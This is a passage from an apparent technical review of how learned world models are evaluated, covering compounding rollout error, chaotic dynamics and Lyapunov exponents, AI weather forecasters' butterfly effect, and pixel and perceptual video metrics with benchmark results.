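*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives an example from neural networks of a bound far above the measured growth in error. A graph world model represents the state as nodes, such as software tools, joined by edges, such as dependencies between them, and its network passes information along the edges. If the edges are fixed, the paper's bound on the growth of error per step is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's connection matrix times the norms of the network's weight matrices. Across seven kinds of graph with 50 nodes each, this factor ranged from 8.7 for a chain to 224.9 for a complete graph, in which every node is connected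 to every other. The complete graph had the lowest 32-step error of the seven, and its error did not grow between steps 4 and 32, although growth by a factor of 224.9 per step would multiply an error by about $10^{75}$ over 32 steps.

The factor also did not predict which cases were unstable. Rollouts diverged in all three runs on scale-free graphs, where a few nodes have most of the connections and the factor was 24.3, but in none on star-shaped graphs, where it was 29.4. Song and Cai report that larger factors tend to go with faster error growth, but the typical growth rates in all seven groups were close to zero. Part of the mismatch may come from their use of the raw connection matrix, because the example network they describe first rescales that matrix, which reduces its largest eigenvalue to 1 for any connected graph. Even then, the weight matrices alone would give a factor of about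 4.6 for the complete graph, still far above the growth they observed.

Their analysis is more informative about models that predict the edges as well as the nodes. In these models, errors in the edges cause errors in the nodes, and vice versa. Suppose each kind of error would be multiplied by 0.9 per step on its own, but 0.2 times each is also added to the other. Together they grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, so checking them separately could make an unstable model look stable. On graphs with changing edges, models trained on such graphs had about one-eleventh the squared node error after 32 steps of models trained with fixed edges, and did better in all 36 paired comparisons.

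### What makes errors compound in practice

The linear example suggests that the environment's own stability matters most. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested this on simulated linear systems with three state variables and adjustable eigenvalues (the counterparts of $a$). When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the networks' errors soon reached a steady level. As the eigenvalues approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. More random noise in the environment raised the error without making it compound faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 also had little effect on the rate of growth, as long as the norm of the system's matrix stayed within the same limit.

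The size of the errors in these experiments is little evidence of how well the networks learned. In the default set-up, the effect of an action changed at random from one trajectory to the next, so no model could have learned it. Removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold but left the shape of the error curves similar, and the conclusion about stability rests on that shape. However, Lambert and colleagues remark that errors mostly levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

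On these linear systems, changing the network's depth, width or training made little difference. The type of model did matter on three simulated robot tasks, but the ranking changed from task to task. Network design can matter much more when a rollout leaves the training data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compared models with and without layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size. The tests included data from policies other than the one that generated the training data. Errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups without layer normalisation, but adding it stopped the explosions and kept the predicted states within a normal range. Errors are therefore likely to compound in an unstable environment, but the network's design can also cause compounding on its own.

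### Right at every step, wrong over the whole path

In a stochastic environment, a model can predict the correct distribution at every horizon and still be wrong about the sequence as a whole. Suppose a hidden coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether every step gives +1 or every step gives −1. A model that tosses a new coin at each step gives +1 a probability of one half at every step, which is correct as seen from the start of the episode. But it also generates sequences that mix +1 and −1, which the environment never produces, so it has the correct marginal distribution at each step but the wrong joint distribution over the whole sequence.

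The difference appears once the steps are added up. In the environment, the total after ten steps is either +10 or −10, so its variance is 100. In the model, the total is the sum of ten independent tosses, each with variance 1, so its variance is only 10. A total of −10, which might mean that a robot has run out of power, occurs in half of all real episodes but has a probability of only 1 in 1,024 in the model. The average total is 0 in both the environment and the model, so comparing averages would also fail to reveal the fault.

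Ordinary multi-step error doesn't reveal this fault, because it compares predictions with outcomes at one horizon at a time. Scoring the whole path does reveal it, because the correct distribution gives each of the two possible paths a probability of one half, for a log score of 0.69, while the model gives each 1 in 1,024, for a log score of 6.93. Applying the CRPS to the ten-step total would also work. A one-step test would reveal the fault too if it supplied the history, because after a first +1 the next step is certain to be +1, but the model still gives it even odds.

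Real environments have many hidden properties like the coin, such as the weight of an object or the friction of a floor, which stay the same throughout an episode but don't appear in the observations. Ensembles raise the same issue. With the five networks that Chua and colleagues trained, a rollout can switch networks at random at every step or keep one network throughout. Keeping one treats the uncertainty about the dynamics as a fixed unknown, like the coin, while switching lets the networks' errors partly cancel. Lambert and colleagues passed only the average prediction from step to step, even for models that predict distributions, so their results don't apply to rollouts that sample from those distributions.

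### Predicting several steps at once

One response to compounding error is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. A direct multi-step model has a separate function for each horizon, $\hat s_h = f_h(s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{h-1})$, each starting from the true state $s_0$. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared such models with one-step models on cart-pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. They tested both models on each new episode before training on it. The multi-step model generally had lower squared error, except at short horizons in Acrobot. Its rollouts were also better for training a value function, with the same exception. Rollouts of intermediate length worked best, since very short ones added little foresight and very long ones contained too much error.

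The same paper also tests the models on the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The one-step model predicted frames well for three steps and then deteriorated quickly. Its ten-step predictions did not show the ball accurately in any test example, while the multi-step model placed the paddle correctly and sometimes the ball too. The paper calls these results preliminary.

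In the 2019 paper, Asadi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three control tasks, with horizons of up to 8 steps and 100 runs per task. The multi-step model was more accurate at longer horizons, and agents that learned from its rollouts matched or outperformed those that used the one-step model. Training a function for every horizon takes more computation, but the total running time was less than double. Most of the theory in the paper assumes deterministic transitions. The method doesn't entirely prevent errors from spreading when a policy chooses the actions, because each choice still depends on a predicted state.

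Whether direct prediction helps depends partly on whether the model receives the full state. Suppose a camera photographs a pendulum four times per swing, at positions 1, 0, −1 and 0. A photograph taken at the middle doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving, so the best one-step prediction from there is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. From either end, the next position is also 0. The one-step model therefore always predicts 0, and so does its two-step rollout. A direct two-step model can learn that the position two photographs later is always the negative of the current one, and so predict it without error. If the state included velocity, a one-step model could also be perfect.

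*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for stable linear systems. It compares one-step models, direct multi-step models, and one-step models trained to reduce the error of their whole rollout. With the full state available and plenty of data, the ordinary one-step model has the lowest multi-step error and the direct model the highest, because the direct model has more parameters to estimate. When observations leave out part of the state and the models ignore the history, the order reverses, and more data does not change that. The rollout-trained model falls in between in both cases. A small nonlinear simulation gave the same two orderings.

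Rankings by control performance were less consistent. In one system with the full state available, the compromise predicted better than the direct model, but its control performance improved more slowly with more data. In a partly observed system, only the direct model produced a controller that kept the system stable. The theory also does not fully explain the earlier experiments. Multi-step models did well on the cart-pole task even though it provides the full state, perhaps because a neural network trained on limited data fits less exactly than the linear models in the proofs.

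Training on rollouts requires a decision about how much each horizon should count. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a single latent space*, minimise a weighted sum

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h \left\|\hat z_h - z_h\right\|^2$$

of squared latent errors, with weights that decay exponentially with $h$. They derive the idea from the Lipschitz bound. If $K = 1.1$, the bound on the error after ten steps is 15.9 times the one-step bound, so equal contributions would require a weight 254 times smaller. Their complete system reached goals 100 environment steps away in 69.5% of trials on average over five tasks, compared with 38.6% for LeWorldModel. It also has a second latent space and a planner with two levels, so weighted rollouts can't take all the credit.

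Direct prediction is still in use. The model in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) takes the current latent state and a block of actions and outputs all the following latent states at once. On 19 simulated humanoid tasks, an agent trained with it performed best on average among the methods compared. This is only indirect evidence of better prediction, because the scores measure control and the design also makes the agent's training more stable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies for compounding error are useful but none eliminates it.

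### Is multi-step error simply the better measure?

Multi-step error has an advantage over one-step error because it measures accuracy over rollouts, which planners and simulated policies rely on. One-step error can also be a poor guide to planning. Across fifteen saved versions of a block-pushing model, Cheung and He found a correlation of only −0.01 between one-step error and planning success. But a multi-step score depends on further choices, some of which can make it less informative than a one-step score.

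The horizon is one such choice. In Song and Cai's experiments with fixed edges, a network that ignored the graph had a typical one-step squared error of 0.13, about 70 times that of a network that passed messages along the edges (0.0018). After 32 steps, their errors were 0.00030 and 0.00022, respectively. By then the simulated systems had apparently settled down, and both errors were close to the level of the random noise. From a 32-step test alone, the networks would have seemed about equally good. Similarly, Lambert and colleagues found that on their linear systems, a model that predicts zero for every variable at every step had a long-run error comparable to that of the neural networks, although it would be useless for control.

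Unstable systems have the opposite problem, most severely when they are chaotic. In the linear example with $a = 1.1$ and fixed actions, the last ten of the 50 steps account for 86% of the summed squared error, so an average over the rollout mostly reflects its end. A planner that looks 12 steps ahead, as PlaNet does, would never use those predictions. Comparing models over the same number of steps can also mislead when they run at different rates. Lambert and colleagues found that a model of a small quadrotor was more accurate over a given number of steps when trained on data recorded at a lower frequency, even though those steps covered more time. Plotting error against time, next to the curve for a frozen world, avoids most of these problems.

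The choice of actions matters just as much. Suppose we record the actions of the policy $u = -0.5x$ on the system with $a = 1.1$ and replay them in the model. The replayed actions don't respond to the model's predictions, and the error after 50 steps is 1.16. If the policy runs inside the model instead, the error is 0.0025. Replay is the right test for a plan that will be executed without feedback, while a closed-loop rollout is the right test for evaluating that policy. Closed-loop tests can also hide differences between systems. Under the feedback policy, the errors for the three values of $a$ all lie between 0.0017 and 0.0025, even though fixed actions would produce an error of 1.16 in one of the systems.

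Finally, multi-step error penalises small shifts in timing, even when they are harmless. Suppose a model reproduces a swinging pendulum perfectly except that each swing takes 1% too long. After about 17 swings, the prediction is a sixth of a cycle behind, and its mean squared error equals that of a model in which the pendulum hangs motionless. After 50 swings, the prediction is on the opposite side from the real pendulum, and its squared error is four times that of the motionless model. Yet it still has the right height and nearly the right speed of swing, unlike the motionless model. Shifting or stretching the predicted sequence to fit the real one before comparing them reduces the penalty. That is reasonable if the goal is to know how high the pendulum swings, but it would hide timing errors that matter if a robot has to catch the pendulum.

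## Long-run behaviour in chaotic systems

A late pendulum forecast becomes a good one if we shift it in time. No such correction works for a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially even though the states stay within bounds. The standard example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified description of rising warm air:

$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

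The dots denote rates of change. The state loops around one of two centres and switches between them at irregular intervals, tracing a shape like a pair of wings. Almost every run ends up on this shape, which is the system's attractor. Two runs that start from almost the same state stay close until one switches wings and the other doesn't.

### The prediction horizon

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny error grows. If the largest exponent is $\lambda$, an initial error $e_0$ becomes about $e_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$. A system with several variables has as many exponents as variables. To define them, let $J_t$ be the Jacobian at step $t$, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. Then

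$$\lambda_i = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \log \sigma_i\left(J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\right)$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the whole product stretches or shrinks errors in different directions. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual classification. A bounded system with a positive exponent is chaotic, a stable cycle has a largest exponent of zero, and a stable resting state has only negative exponents. The earlier linear system with $a = 1.1$ has an exponent of $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$ per step, but it isn't chaotic, because its states can grow without limit.

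A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance $\delta$. Setting $e_0 e^{\lambda t} = \delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the prediction horizon:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(\delta / e_0)}{\lambda}$$

For the Lorenz system, $\lambda$ is about 0.9 per unit of time. With a tolerance of 1 and an initial error of 0.001, the horizon is $6.9/0.9 \approx 7.7$ time units. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely only doubles the horizon, to 15.4.

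Measuring the starting state perfectly would not help much either, because the model's own errors grow in the same way. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) derives an approximate bound of $L^n\left(e_0 + \varepsilon/(L-1)\right)$ on the error after $n$ steps, where $e_0$ is the initial error, $\varepsilon$ is the one-step error and $L$ is the growth factor per step. For the Lorenz system with steps of 0.01 time units, $L$ is about 1.009, so the one-step error adds as much to the bound as an initial error about 111 times its size. A model with a one-step error of 0.00001, started from exactly the right state, then has a guaranteed horizon of about 7.6 time units, slightly shorter than that of a perfect model started 0.001 away. The model's errors may partly cancel, which would keep the forecast accurate for longer, but not indefinitely.

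Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, measure the horizon directly as the time until a model's normalised error passes a threshold. They multiply this time by $\lambda$ to make horizons comparable between fast and slow systems.

### Three things to compare instead

Beyond the horizon at which a model can predict a chaotic system's exact path, it can still predict the system's typical behaviour. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, a forecast of the distribution of states can stay accurate at any horizon, even though chaos rules out such a guarantee for a single predicted path.

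The most direct comparison is between long-run distributions, the share of time that the model and the environment spend in each region of the state space. Evaluators run the model for a long time, discard the early states and compare the rest with states recorded from the environment, for example by the Wasserstein distance. According to Durstewitz and colleagues, researchers usually simulate at least 1,000 steps and often more than 10,000, because a short run may not have reached the attractor.

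A power spectrum shows how a variable's variation divides among slow and fast frequencies. One takes the Fourier transform of each variable, smooths the result and scales it to a total of 1. The Hellinger distance between two spectra $F$ and $G$,

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{F(\omega)\,G(\omega)}\, d\omega}$$

is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no frequency in common. The smoothing is a matter of judgement, since too much of it hides a missing peak and too little leaves random differences between two runs of the same system. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) uses a smoothing width of 20 for simulated systems and 2 for short real recordings.

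The third option is to compare the Lyapunov exponents themselves. With a model, one can follow a set of small errors through its Jacobians, make them perpendicular again after each step, and average the logarithms of their growth. Recordings of the environment don't include Jacobians, so the Rosenstein algorithm finds moments when the recorded state was nearly the same, tracks how the paths separate afterwards, and takes the slope of the logarithm of their distance over time as the largest exponent. The slope is meaningful only until the distance approaches the size of the attractor, so the result depends on how many steps one includes. Measurement noise also distorts the distances between the closest pairs.

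Even exact values of all three can mislead. Suppose the environment is the tent map, which turns a state $x$ between 0 and 1 into $2x$ if $x < 1/2$ and into $2 - 2x$ otherwise. Over a long run, its states spread evenly between 0 and 1. Successive states are uncorrelated, so the spectrum is flat. Small errors double at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

| Model | Distribution | Spectrum | Exponent | Mean squared one-step error |
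|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$, minus 1 if the result exceeds 1 | right | wrong | right | 0.167 |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | right | right | undefined | 0.167 |
| An upside-down tent (1 minus the true next state) | right | right | right | 0.333 |
| Always 0.5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.083 |

The upside-down tent passes all three tests, yet its squared error is four times that of a model that always predicts the average.

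Comparing the distributions of successive pairs of states can distinguish systems whose individual states have the same long-run distribution. If we plot the next state against the current one, the tent map gives a peak, the upside-down tent map gives a valley, and random numbers fill the square. More generally, *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) proves that two systems with the same long-run distribution over sequences of successive measurements are the same up to a continuous relabelling of their states. A few such distributions from different measurements usually remove that ambiguity.

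### A small error with the wrong dynamics

In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 points from a run of the Lorenz system. Each network predicted the state's rate of change, and a numerical solver used this to compute the state 0.01 time units later. A network trained on squared one-step error had an average relative error below 5% in the rates of change on 8,000 test points. But when run from a random starting state, it followed a path unlike almost any the true system would take.

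The true exponents are 0.90, 0 and −14.52, and the network's are 0.87, 0.009 and −4.82. Someone who checked only the largest exponent would have passed the network. The negative exponent describes how quickly a disturbed state returns to the attractor. In the true system, such a disturbance shrinks to 23% of its size in 0.1 time units, but at the network's rate it would shrink only to 62%.

Park and colleagues then added the derivative to the loss:

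$$\left\|F_\theta(s) - F(s)\right\|^2 + \beta \left\|J_\theta(s) - J(s)\right\|^2$$

Here $F$ is the true one-step map, $F_\theta$ is the network's, $J$ and $J_\theta$ are their Jacobians, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The new exponents were 0.88, −0.001 and −14.54. The Wasserstein distance from the true long-run distribution fell from 18.97 to 0.68 for a plain network and from 1.36 to 0.14 for a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their input. Ordinary training had already brought the residual network fairly close to the right distribution, although its exponents were even further off than the plain network's.

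A function can be accurate in value and badly wrong in slope. For example, an error of $0.001\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but it changes the slope by as much as 1. Because one-step error depends on the values, it can be small even when the slope is wrong, and the slope determines how much an error grows or shrinks from one step to the next.

Park and colleagues explain the improvement in long-run statistics using a result called shadowing, which applies to an idealised class of chaotic systems in which errors grow or shrink at definite rates everywhere. If a model of such a system is close to it in both value and derivative, each of the model's rollouts stays close to some true path with a slightly different start. The rollout is wrong as a forecast but is still an example of something the system could do. However, the true path may be very unusual, in which case the statistics are still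 wrong. On one modified tent map, a network trained with the derivative fitted the map well but had an exponent of 0.50, against a true value of 0.32.

The Lorenz system doesn't belong to the idealised class, so the evidence for derivative training comes mainly from the experiments. In one, on a system with 127 variables, the best derivative-trained network estimated more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, while the best ordinary network estimated only two of them that accurately.

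The method needs the true derivatives, which recordings don't supply. Training on 50-step rollouts provides some of the same information, but it only moved the plain network's negative exponent to −9.88. Ko and colleagues found a better substitute, which is to group nearby recorded states and train the model to reproduce how each group spreads out or contracts over the next steps. They leave out the closest neighbours because the distances between them are mostly noise.

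On Lorenz data with 10% noise, ordinary training gave moderately accurate rates of change over most of the attractor but "completely erroneous" Jacobians, and the neighbour method improved both. A rival method that matches the long-run distribution directly got slightly better long-run statistics than the neighbour method but worse Jacobians. With little noise, even ordinary training reproduced the attractor, so a model with low prediction error doesn't always have the wrong dynamics. Ordinary training in these experiments used ten-step rollouts, which may partly explain why it did better than in the earlier experiments.

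### Small disturbances in weather forecasts

In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones. Tiny disturbances grow very fast in storm clouds, then spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks they affect weather patterns across the planet. Selz and Craig reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this process. If every error doubled daily, each tenfold improvement in measurement would add 3.3 days to the prediction horizon, and the horizon could be extended indefinitely. Because smaller errors grow faster, each improvement adds less time than the one before, and the horizon has a limit.

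In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether disturbances grow at a realistic rate in Pangu-Weather, a neural network that forecasts global weather. Tiny disturbances grew far too slowly, which would wrongly suggest that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Disturbances as large as today's measurement uncertainty grew much as they do in physics-based models. Growth also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather strongly damped random disturbances in its first step, while patterns selected for their growth grew from the start.

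In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran six machine-learned forecasters, each from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, the variance of the winds across the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Some of the learned models showed no fast growth at all. In others, the fast growth came from numerical noise and wasn't concentrated in areas of rain, where it should have been. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost their fast growth entirely when run on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, so a test of the growth rate alone would have counted rounding errors as realistic behaviour.

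One suspected cause is blurring. A model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, its best forecast is 5 mm for both. Selz and Craig add that the training data are uncertain estimates of past weather. A network that averages over all the weather states consistent with such an estimate should give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical starting states.

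Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that learned models miss the rapid growth of small errors mainly because their training data leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design, all on squared error, on a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at short time steps reproduced the rapid error growth. A network trained on only the slow variables, at ten times the solver's time step, had a largest Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small, but it forecast the slow variables better. Since all the networks used the same loss, the blurring caused by squared error can't be the whole explanation.

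They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the fast growth. The 1-hour network came closer to the expected growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors compound more often. It also produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

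Newer forecasters that predict distributions blur less, partly because some train on the CRPS. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physics-based forecast. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of wind energy at each spatial scale, but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines physical equations with a network, reproduced this transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales. It also failed to show fast error growth at wavelengths of about 400 km. The other three could not fail this test, because their forecasts already differed from one another as much as expected at that scale. This study and the six-forecaster test both covered the whole globe, but started from a single date in June 2021.

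The missing butterfly effect does little harm to everyday forecasting at present. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect would dominate only if the uncertainty in initial conditions fell to about a tenth of today's level. Its absence matters more to anyone who uses these models to study how predictable the weather is.

### Right statistics, useless predictions

Some methods train directly on long-run behaviour. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) does so because requiring a model of a chaotic system to follow one path at every step can be needlessly strict. However, a model trained this way can have the right statistics but make useless next-step predictions, like the random numbers in the tent-map example.

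Park and colleagues found a milder case in a generative model that adds random noise to its latent state. After training on 614,400 points, the model matched the Lorenz system's long-run distribution well, but its rates of change were wrong. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.84, close to the true value. When they removed the noise and switched to another solver, the exponent fell to −0.44, so the learned equations were apparently not chaotic without the noise.

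A forecaster can also match a system's power spectrum without having captured its dynamics. *Context parroting* (2025) tests a forecaster that copies earlier stretches of the recording. On chaotic systems, it beat several large pretrained forecasting models in short-term accuracy and matched the power spectra best, even though its predictions repeat periodically and a chaotic system never does. The largest Lyapunov exponent would distinguish the two, since it is zero for a periodic forecast and positive for a chaotic system.

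The Lorenz system and the weather models have no actions. In an environment with actions, long-run statistics also depend on the policy. For example, a cart-pole stays near upright under a good controller but may swing through every angle under a poor one. A fair comparison therefore runs the same policy in the model and the environment, and agreement under one policy is weak evidence of agreement under another. Long-run statistics may be enough to estimate a policy's average reward over thousands of steps, but a planner that looks 12 steps ahead, like PlaNet, needs accurate short-term predictions.

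## Pixel error and visual quality

When a transition model predicts camera images, an evaluator can score those images directly. This requires only a recording of what actually happened, and some scores don't require a recording at all. But an image may not show the full state, and the part that matters for a task may cover only a few pixels.

### What the scores compare

Let $x$ be the true frame and $\hat x$ the predicted one, each with $N$ values between 0 and 1. The pixel mean squared error (MSE) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) are

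$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\hat x_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

PSNR expresses mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and higher is better. Cutting the error to a tenth adds 10 dB. Neither score depends on what the pixels depict, so an error in the sky counts as much as an equal error on the object a robot is about to grasp.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. If $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_{x\hat x}$ are the means, variances and covariance within a window, the window's score is

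$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat x} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat x}^2+c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. SSIM is more sensitive to lost edges and texture than pixel error is, but it averages over all windows and ignores which of them matter.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by passing each through a pretrained recognition network and measuring the distance between the resulting internal features. Lower scores are better. LPIPS matches human judgement more closely than pixel error does and penalises blur more, but it is insensitive to anything those features represent poorly.

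The Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares two collections of videos. A pretrained network turns each clip into a feature vector, and the evaluator fits one Gaussian to the vectors of the real clips and another to those of the generated clips. With means $\mu, \hat\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma, \hat\Sigma$, the distance is

$$\|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma + \hat\Sigma - 2(\Sigma\hat\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

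The Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the distribution of generated videos with that of real ones, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) does the same for single images. Neither compares each prediction with what actually happened. Suppose half the recordings show a push to the left and half a push to the right, all from the same starting frame. A model that predicts the left-push video for every push to the right, and vice versa, generates the same collection of clips as the environment, so its FVD is 0 even though every prediction is wrong.

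Other scores use no true outcome at all. They come from networks trained on human ratings, which grade a picture for sharpness or attractiveness.

### The missing ball

The table gives the errors of three imperfect predictions of a 64-by-64 greyscale frame that is black except for a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels.

| Prediction | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 0.0010 | 30 dB |
| Ball in the wrong place | 0.0020 | 27 dB |
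| Ball correct, background too bright by 0.05 | 0.0025 | 26 dB |

The empty frame has the lowest pixel error, although it omits the game's only moving object. Its error is even lower than that of predicting no change. When the four-pixel ball moves clear of its old position, predicting no change gets eight pixels wrong, while the empty frame gets four wrong.

Training on pixel error can also lead a model to erase the ball. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten places. Drawing it in one of them at random has an expected error of 0.0018, and leaving it out has an error of 0.0010. The lowest expected error, 0.0009, comes from drawing ten faint balls at a tenth of the true brightness, which would look almost like an empty frame. The earlier coin example has the same averaging problem, but it is worse here because the ball covers so little of the picture.

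SSIM does not reliably solve the problem, because whether it scores the model that kept the ball higher depends on the colour of the background. With 7 by 7 pixel windows and the usual constants, the empty frame scores 0.98 on a black background, because fewer than 2% of the windows touch the ball. The frame that has the correct ball but is too bright scores only about 0.05, because SSIM measures brightness in relative terms and even a faint grey is far from black. On a mid-grey background, the frame that is too bright scores above 0.99, and the empty frame still scores 0.98.

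The earlier one-step model of the Atari game Breakout had this kind of problem with the ball, even though the player's main task is to hit it.

### What happens while the camera looks away

If a ball rolls behind a wall, a model that doesn't keep track of it makes no pixel error until the ball should reappear. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators for this failure. Each test specifies a scene and an event, such as a cat jumping onto a bed, and has the camera turn away and come back. If the model has kept track of the event, the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns.

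A video can look clean and still show the wrong outcome. In one clip from tests covering 23 models and 9,600 videos, a person in a meeting room was supposed to sit down while out of view. The picture stayed clean and the camera followed the requested path, but the person was still standing by the screen when they came back into view. The clip scored 0.85 for visual integrity, which measures whether the frames are free of cuts, disappearances and structural collapse, but 0.54 for the state on return. The visual integrity score comes from a pretrained image network, so it doesn't give the clip's pixel error.

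The state score comes from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and here answers yes-or-no questions about the video. Human judges' rankings of video pairs broadly agreed with the score, with a rank correlation of 0.66 over 136 pairs.

In other clips, a cup that should have been knocked over came back upright, and one seated person came back as two crouching figures. Changes that left an object in the same place, such as folding a blanket, were harder to preserve than changes of position. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can track a new position, but not a fold, against the static background.

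Only 2,073 of the videos hid the object and then showed it again clearly enough to judge. Some of the best-looking models could rarely be tested because their cameras barely moved. Kling, a commercial generator, showed a hidden object again in just 3.3% of its videos. Gen3C, which builds a three-dimensional record of the scene, did so in 73%, but its state score when the object reappeared was only 0.64. In one family of models, increasing the size from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters left visual integrity almost unchanged and lowered the state score from 0.66 to 0.62.

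Models that handle visible events well are more likely to handle hidden ones well. Across the 23 models, scores for events in view correlated at 0.60 to 0.79 with scores for what came back into view. The correlation is imperfect, so a test of hidden state still has to bring what was hidden back into view.

### Do better pictures lead to better actions?

Hou and colleagues hold that predictive quality matters in robotics only as far as it is useful for action. Several benchmarks have measured how closely predictive quality is related to that usefulness.

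*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents video models as planning aids. The agent proposes several plans, the model generates what the camera would see under each, and the agent carries out the plan whose video looks best for the task. In one task, the agent must identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle, and can move to get a better view. A vision-language agent succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes without a video model and in 55% to 65% with one.

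Success did not follow visual quality, as measured by two networks trained on human preferences. It did rise with a score called controllability, which measures image accuracy as 1 minus the LPIPS between the predicted and true frames. The result therefore supports judging models by comparing their images with what really happened rather than by how attractive the images are.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned six of the generators on recorded actions and the resulting views, and all six did better on the recognition task. Stable Video Diffusion, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 57.7% to 61.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 rose from 58.3% to 62.6%. With 551 episodes, each success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the individual gains are uncertain, but chance is less likely to explain gains in all six. The best result, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4,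 a commercial model that takes text prompts and was not fine-tuned this way.

On robot manipulation, the best video model raised the vision-language agent's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.5% of 200 episodes, a difference of four episodes. When a weaker policy proposed the plans, the same video model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. A model's apparent usefulness can therefore depend heavily on the policy it assists.

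*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on videos of a simulated two-armed robot and averaged 16 measures of sharpness, motion, consistency, geometry and instruction following into one score. One of the 16 measures is higher when a model produces different videos for different instructions, whether or not the videos are right. The combined score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on generated data, and 0.360 with the success of plans derived from the videos.

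Shang and colleagues take these figures as evidence of a gap between a model's visual quality and its usefulness. The evidence is thin, because their task results cover only six models and two tasks, pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle. With six models, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. The plans also worked poorly for every model. The best model overall succeeded in 20% and 21% of attempts on the two tasks, while an ordinary robot policy succeeded in 77% and 66%.

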